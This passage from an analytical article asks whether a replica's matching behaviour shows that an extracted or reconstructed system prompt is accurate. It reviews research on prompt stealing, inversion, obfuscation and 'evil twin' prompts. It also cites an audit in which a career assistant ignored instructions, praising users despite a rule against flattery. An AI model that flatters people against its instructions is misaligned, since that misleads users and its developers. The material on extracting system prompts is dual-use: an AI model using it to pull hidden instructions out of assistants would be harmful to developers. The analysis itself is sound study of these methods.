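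Better questions would reduce the number of GPTs needed much further. If diagnostic questions lowered the control's score to 0.70 and left the other figures unchanged, a margin of 0.05 would still be less than half the distance from the control to the ceiling. The study would then need about 72 GPTs if their scores were independent, or 23 with the correlation, which is a realistic number of developers to recruit.

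When the behavioural scores are final, the testers open the originals and count how many rules each recovered text contains, changes or invents. They could then check Wei and Xue's premise on GPTs that people actually use. They could also find the behavioural score that best separates accurate texts from inaccurate ones, confirm it with a second group of developers, and only then apply it to GPTs whose originals remain hidden.

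## Whether similar behaviour shows similar instructions

Wei and Xue assumed that the more alike two GPTs behave, the more alike their instructions are. Anyone who judges a recovered text by its replica makes some version of this assumption. It runs together two claims:

- Similar instructions produce similar behaviour.
- Similar behaviour shows similar instructions.

A tester has to infer similar instructions from similar behaviour. Most of the experimental evidence concerns whether similar instructions produce similar behaviour, because researchers usually start with a prompt, copy or paraphrase it, and then compare the answers.

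Similar instructions usually produce similar behaviour. If someone gives a hardware shop's instructions to another assistant on the same model, it will answer much as the shop's own assistant does. There are exceptions, since changing one verb can turn an offer into a refusal. But assistants can also behave alike when their instructions differ. A rival shop's stock assistant would answer most questions about drills in the same way, even if its instructions were written independently.

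### How many other texts would pass

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let T mean that the recovered text closely resembles the original, and M that its replica matches the target in the test. Then

P(T | M) = P(M | T) P(T) / [P(M | T) P(T) + P(M | not T) P(not T)]

Evidence for the first claim gives only P(M | T), the chance that an accurate text passes. How likely a passing text is to be accurate also depends on P(M | not T), the chance that an inaccurate text passes, and on P(T), the probability before the test that the text is accurate.

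Suppose a method that guesses instructions from answers produces 1,000 texts, of which 20 are accurate. If 19 of the accurate texts and half of the 980 inaccurate ones (490) pass the behaviour comparison, a text that passes has a 19 in 509 chance of being accurate, or 3.7%. The table compares this method with an extraction method that gets 800 of 1,000 texts right. All the starting figures are invented.

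| Inaccurate texts that pass | Chance that a passing guess is accurate | Chance that a passing extraction is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 16% | 97% |
| 50% | 3.7% | 88% |
| 95% | 2% | 80% |

In the last row, inaccurate texts pass as often as accurate ones, so passing the test doesn't change the chance that a text is accurate. A tester can roughly estimate which row applies by running several independently written prompts for the same task and counting how many pass.

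Arbitrary details can make the inference much stronger. Suppose a text contains three of them, such as the threshold of five for reservations, and a guesser would get each one right one time in ten. If the details are independent, all three would be correct in only 1 in 1,000 inaccurate texts. If the target's behaviour confirms all three, a text that had a 2% chance of being accurate now has a 95% chance. Another such detail is the story that the Math GPT starts when someone enters 4.

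This calculation assumes that whoever wrote the text hadn't seen the behaviour. A person who watches the shop's assistant offer reservations at four items but not at five can write down the rule without seeing any of the prompt.

### Evidence for the assumption

In 2024, Sha and Zhang argued that answer similarity is a better measure of a stolen prompt than prompt similarity. They recovered prompts from answers by ChatGPT and LLaMA and measured both similarities with embeddings. For their baseline, they asked ChatGPT to guess the question behind an answer, skipping the full method's first step of predicting the type of prompt. The table shows how each similarity changed from the baseline to the full method.

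| Type of prompt | Model | Questions from | Prompt similarity | Answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | ChatGPT | RetrievalQA | 0.785 → 0.803 | 0.616 → 0.703 |
| Role | ChatGPT | Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.792 → 0.799 | 0.658 → 0.699 |
| Role | LLaMA | RetrievalQA | 0.802 → 0.745 | 0.743 → 0.756 |
| Role | LLaMA | Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.711 → 0.773 | 0.695 → 0.732 |
| Worked examples | ChatGPT | RetrievalQA | 0.450 → 0.501 | 0.712 → 0.523 |
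| Worked examples | ChatGPT | Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.489 → 0.562 | 0.615 → 0.562 |

Sha and Zhang concluded that for role-based prompts, a prompt closer to the original gives an answer closer to the original answer. Three of the four comparisons with roles fit this, but in the other one the prompts became less alike while the answers became more alike. In both comparisons with worked examples, prompt similarity and answer similarity also moved in opposite directions.

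They prefer answer similarity because a thief wants a prompt that produces similar answers. That is a good reason to use it to judge whether the theft succeeded. But it doesn't support the idea that the stolen text resembles the original, because a thief with that goal doesn't need the text to match.

The research also covers user prompts, which contain the question itself. If a recovered user prompt gets the question wrong, the answer will be on the wrong subject, so similar answers show that part of the text is right. In a replica test, however, the tester asks both assistants the same question, so the answers will share a subject whatever the instructions are. System prompts are also harder to recover. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports much lower scores for system prompts than for user prompts, probably because training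 discourages models from revealing system prompts.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence, since they studied system prompts and used unrelated prompts as a control. In 118 of their 128 comparisons, the copy's answers were closer to the original's than the unrelated prompt's were. (They also list 11 failures, which would leave 117.) Because the unrelated prompts described different tasks, this result suggests only that a copy whose answers closely match the original's has instructions for roughly the same task.

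Two prompts can produce the same answer even when they leave a model in different internal states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts do leave different states, from which the prompt can in principle be worked out. One of its experiments used pairs of prompts that led to the same next word and differed only in a separator, such as an arrow instead of a colon. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were still 4.2 units apart for translation and 8.2 for arithmetic. A chatbot user sees only the answer, so they couldn't use this difference to tell the prompts apart.

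Longer outputs narrow down which instructions could have produced them. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) searched for the exact input behind a model's output and succeeded more often when it had more of the output, though with diminishing returns. Longer inputs were harder to recover, and commercial system prompts often run to thousands of words.

### Prompts built to match behaviour and hide the text

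Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, tried to separate behaviour from text on purpose. They wanted developers to be able to replace a prompt *s* with a substitute that produces the same answers but is useless to anyone who steals it. Their method looks for the substitute *s′* that minimises

Σ ℓ(s, s′, u), summed over a set of sample questions u

where ℓ measures how much the model's outputs under the two prompts differ. It has two parts. One penalises the substitute if it makes the words of the original's answer less likely, and the other penalises any difference in the probabilities of all the possible next words. The formula doesn't mention the wording of *s* at all, and the search starts from random tokens.

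The method has two versions. The first changes ordinary tokens. At each step, an algorithm estimates which replacements would bring the outputs closer together, tries them and keeps the best. The second directly adjusts the vectors that a model converts tokens into before doing anything else. The resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any word.

Pape and colleagues ran both versions on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with prompts that asked it to answer in a particular style, such as a pirate accent. They used 640 questions for the search and 160 for testing, and generated five answers to each test question under each prompt. They also tested a blank prompt and measured the original prompt's agreement with itself, which gave their results a floor and a ceiling.

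Four of the eight measures compare words: BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR (which also counts synonyms as matches) and NIST (a variant of BLEU that gives rare word sequences more weight). CharacTER and ChrF compare characters, and BERTScore and embedding similarity compare meaning.

| Measure | Blank prompt | Tokens | Vectors | Original with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 18.07 | 33.00 | 40.32 | 37.06 |
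| ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| METEOR | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| NIST | 2.10 | 3.22 | 3.57 | 3.14 |
| CharacTER (lower is closer) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| ChrF | 40.01 | 47.82 | 51.20 | 49.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The token version reached the ceiling on embedding similarity and covered 79% of the distance from floor to ceiling on BLEU. The vectors exceeded the ceiling on all eight measures. Pape and colleagues suggest that the vectors may produce more consistent answers than the original prompt, or that the difference is random. For at least the token version, they also reported the best value each measure reached at any point in the search, which makes the substitutes look better.

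The token version failed to hide the text. One substitute for the pirate prompt was mostly nonsense but contained the words "Speak pirate tone". Across the style prompts, the substitutes averaged an embedding similarity of 0.49 to the originals, compared with 0.11 for random tokens. When the researchers pushed the search towards less readable text, the answers became less similar to those from the original prompts on every measure. They concluded that the tokens have to carry information about the required behaviour.

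For a tester, this failure is some of the best evidence for the assumption that similar behaviour shows similar instructions. It suggests that a text which makes a model talk like a pirate will probably mention pirates, even when that is unwanted. But these prompts were only about ten tokens long and had one obvious effect. A rule that affects one answer in 200 would influence the search far less.

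The vectors hid the text much better. All 105 extraction attempts per dataset failed, whereas the same attempts recovered the ordinary pirate prompt word for word about 15 times. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token gave texts no closer to the originals than random texts were (0.26 against 0.27). Only a further search, with full access to both the model and the vectors, recovered fragments such as "pirate accents".

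They also tried the method on the leaked prompt of Manga Miko, a custom GPT that plays an affectionate anime girlfriend. On all eight measures, the vectors' answers again matched the original's more closely than the original's answers matched each other, with an embedding similarity of 0.80 against 0.77. But the blank prompt scored 0.74, only 0.03 below the original's own score. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, and mostly tested whether the answers reproduced the character's giggles and winks. Manga Miko's prompt also requires friendly and respectful conversation, but questions about astrology or geography would rarely show whether the vectors preserve that requirement.

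In the same study, Pape and colleagues also trained the model on answers it had given under the original prompt, so that the behaviour was in its weights instead of its instructions. The trained model's answers scored 0.82 on embedding similarity to the original's, about the same as the answers produced with the vectors. Two assistants can therefore behave alike even when one of them has no written instructions for that behaviour.

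### The objection that these cases are artificial

Engineered collisions may be relevant to ordinary recovered prompts, because many reconstruction methods also search for whatever text best reproduces the target's answers. Such a search can select a text that matches the original prompt's behaviour but not its instructions. The similarity is limited, since a recovered prompt is text rather than a list of vectors, and anyone reading it would notice if it were full of nonsense.

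The clearest demonstration comes from Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, who weren't trying to hide anything. They generated 100 outputs from each of 100 prompts and looked for the prompt that made those outputs most likely:

p = argmax Σ log P(dᵢ | p)

where d₁ to d₁₀₀ are the outputs. They measured success by the average of log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p) over outputs from the original prompt p\*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two prompts give every output the same probability. One of their examples was a request about soil:

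| Source | Prompt | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name two ways to aerate soil. | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess from the outputs | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 |
| Optimised | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

GPT-4's version reads much better but behaves less like the original. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, the optimised prompt came closer to the original's behaviour for 92 of the 100 prompts. The garbled text about soil also kept the request for two ways, which GPT-4's guess lost, because it contains "két", Hungarian for "two". As with the pirates, matching the behaviour recovered some of the content but not the wording.

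These were user prompts, and the search needed the model's exact probabilities, which also let Melamed and colleagues tell that the original was better than nearly every optimised version. An outsider with only a few sampled answers could easily miss the difference. Many of the garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top mark to 75 of 100 answers from Gemini Pro, but to only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

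Methods that write candidates in ordinary language avoid the gibberish but still select for behaviour. Yang and colleagues revise their prompts according to how the answers differ from the target's, and *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) improves a prompt step by step from as few as five outputs. Suppose that each inaccurate candidate has a 10% chance of matching the target on the questions used, and that a method tries 20 independent candidates. The chance that at least one of them matches is

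1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

This moves the method most of the way from the 10% row to the last row in the table of passing texts above. Testing the chosen candidate on new questions removes the part of the match that came from luck, but it doesn't rule out candidates that really behave like the target and contain different instructions.

### When closer texts don't score higher

If behaviour were a good measure of text, a more faithful copy should at least score higher than a less faithful one. Chen and colleagues tested this with simulated extractions, which were imperfect versions of a prompt written by a language model at three levels of quality. They compared these with their own careful paraphrases, using Claude for both the original and the copy. The figures are AUCs for telling each copy from an unrelated prompt.

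| Copy | MMLU | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Careful paraphrase | 0.886 | 0.985 |
| Good extraction | 0.935 | 0.984 |
| Partial extraction | 0.959 | 0.980 |
| Noisy extraction | 0.982 | 1.00 |

The noisiest copy scored highest on both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that even imperfect extractions keep the original's framing and phrasing, while a paraphrase brings in its author's style. That could explain why extractions beat paraphrases on MMLU, but not why a noisy extraction beat a good one. Chance may partly explain the result, since there was one pair of models and apparently one copy at each level. In any case, ranking these four texts by behaviour on MMLU would have put the worst extraction first.

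Another of their experiments makes the hypothesis less convincing. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite copied prompts at three strengths, from swapping synonyms to a complete rewrite. The complete rewrites still had AUCs of at least 0.889 on all six benchmarks tested. On MMLU, swapping synonyms raised the AUC from 0.862 to 0.966. If phrasing mattered as much as the hypothesis requires, rewriting should have lowered the AUCs more.

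A nearly perfect text can also score badly. Adding the sentence about a formal tone, described earlier, lowered the AUC on MNLI from 0.978 almost to chance level, and random padding lowered it to 0.771. Either result would probably make a tester doubt a text that contained all of the original's instructions.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) compares both the text of prompts and the results they produce. An expert wrote a prompt for searching published articles for measurements of how strongly calcium binds to a heart protein. Seven models then wrote their own prompts for the same task, without copying the expert's. The researchers checked each model's prompt against 38 components of the expert's prompt and had the model apply its own prompt to eight articles five times.

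Closeness to the expert's prompt did not strongly predict accuracy (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.43). DeepSeek V4 wrote the second-closest prompt but came fifth in accuracy, while Opus 4.8 wrote the fourth-closest and came second. This is weak evidence against the assumption, because each model ran its own prompt and a strong model can do well with a poor one. With seven models, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

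Comparing each model's accuracy with the two prompts is more informative. All seven models were less accurate with their own prompt than with the expert's. GPT-5.5, whose prompt covered 88% of the components, fell from 95.6% to 90.3% overall, but only from 99.2% to 98.1% on the binding constants. Across the models, the largest average drop, 27.5 percentage points, was in identifying the method used for a measurement. Romanov and colleagues think this was because the expert's prompt gave more explicit instructions on such points. The missing instructions therefore affected behaviour, but someone who checked only GPT-5.5's binding constants would have seen little sign of it.

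### Instructions that leave no trace

Some parts of a prompt never affect the answers, or affect them so rarely that no practical test would detect the effect. A replica without those parts will match the target as well as one that has them.

A rule in the prompt may never apply during the test. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, prepared for a 2027 conference) audited an assistant that used GPT-4o to help people think about their careers. Its prompt contained scripts for users who mentioned self-harm or asked to stop early. The assistant used these scripts correctly, but it needed them only a handful of times in more than 9,000 replies, so a sample of 100 ordinary replies would probably contain no sign of them.

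The model may also do what a rule requires without being given the rule. One of Pape and colleagues' prompts only described the model as a question-answering assistant and instructed it to reply directly with the answer. On TruthfulQA, outputs from a blank prompt had an embedding similarity of 0.85 to outputs from this prompt, which scored 0.86 when compared with itself. The instruction had almost no effect on the meaning of the outputs because the questions alone were enough to make the model answer them. When the original prompt was an instruction to summarise news articles, the blank prompt scored only 0.73 and the original 0.92, since an article alone doesn't indicate what the model should do with it.

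An answer can fail to reveal even the role that the prompt assigned. Sha and Zhang trained a classifier to tell from an answer which of 15 roles the prompt had assigned. It was right 67% to 73% of the time when ChatGPT had chosen a role to suit the question, but only 3% to 9% of the time when the role was random, where guessing would give 6.7%. The classifier had probably been inferring the role from the subject, since an answer about the origin of a word suggests an etymologist whether or not the prompt mentions one.

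Models also ignore rules. The career assistant's developers rewrote its prompt between two trials and kept the same model. The second prompt added an instruction to ask "gently challenging follow-up questions", but the assistant challenged users in only 1.2% of its replies, compared with 1.1% under the first prompt. The people in the two trials differed, and human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but the behaviour was clearly rare both times. Even if the difference of 0.1 percentage points were real, a tester would need about 178,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

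Other rules did have an effect. When the first prompt asked for concise replies, 24% had at most two sentences. When the second set a limit of one or two sentences, 72% complied. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the assistant followed only rules that anyone could check from its output. It broke some of those too, such as the first prompt's rule to ask one question at a time, which 39% of its replies broke by asking several.

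An assistant's praise for users can give a misleading picture of its instructions. The second prompt included an instruction not to be overly agreeable or validate everything automatically, yet the assistant praised or reassured users in 51.7% of its replies. Someone reconstructing the prompt from those replies might well write "be warm and affirm what the user says". A replica with that instruction could match the target's behaviour closely even though the instruction is the opposite of the real one.

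The same problem can make a genuine text look wrong. If a tester extracted the line about challenging users and then saw that the target almost never challenged them, the line would look invented. A replica on another model might follow the instruction, in which case including the correct line would make the match worse.

Secrets and internal names often have no visible effect on behaviour either. Suppose the hardware shop's prompt names its main supplier and tells the assistant never to mention it. Replicas whose prompts name the right supplier, the wrong one or none would all decline to answer questions about the supplier. Similarly, matching behaviour can't show whether a leaked password is real if the assistant never uses it.

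### What behaviour is evidence for

How much a match is worth depends on which of the four senses of "accurate" the tester has in mind.

| Meaning of "accurate" | Value of a behavioural match | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The text produces the same behaviour | Good evidence | The test measures this directly, though only for the model and the kinds of questions used |
| The text comes from the target's instructions | Weak evidence, or good if it confirms several arbitrary details | A competent guess at the same job can match on everyday questions, but is unlikely to get unusual numbers and triggers right |
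| The wording is right | No evidence, except for fixed phrases that the prompt prescribes | Complete rewrites behave much like the original |
| The text is complete | Weak evidence for rules that the questions trigger, none for the rest | A missing rule changes nothing if it never applies, if the model would follow it anyway or if the model ignores it |

The exception for arbitrary details holds only if the text was written before anyone had seen those details in the target's answers. Otherwise, a match shows only that the writer described the behaviour correctly. The actual instructions could still be worded differently, contain more rules or, as with the career assistant's praise, be the opposite.
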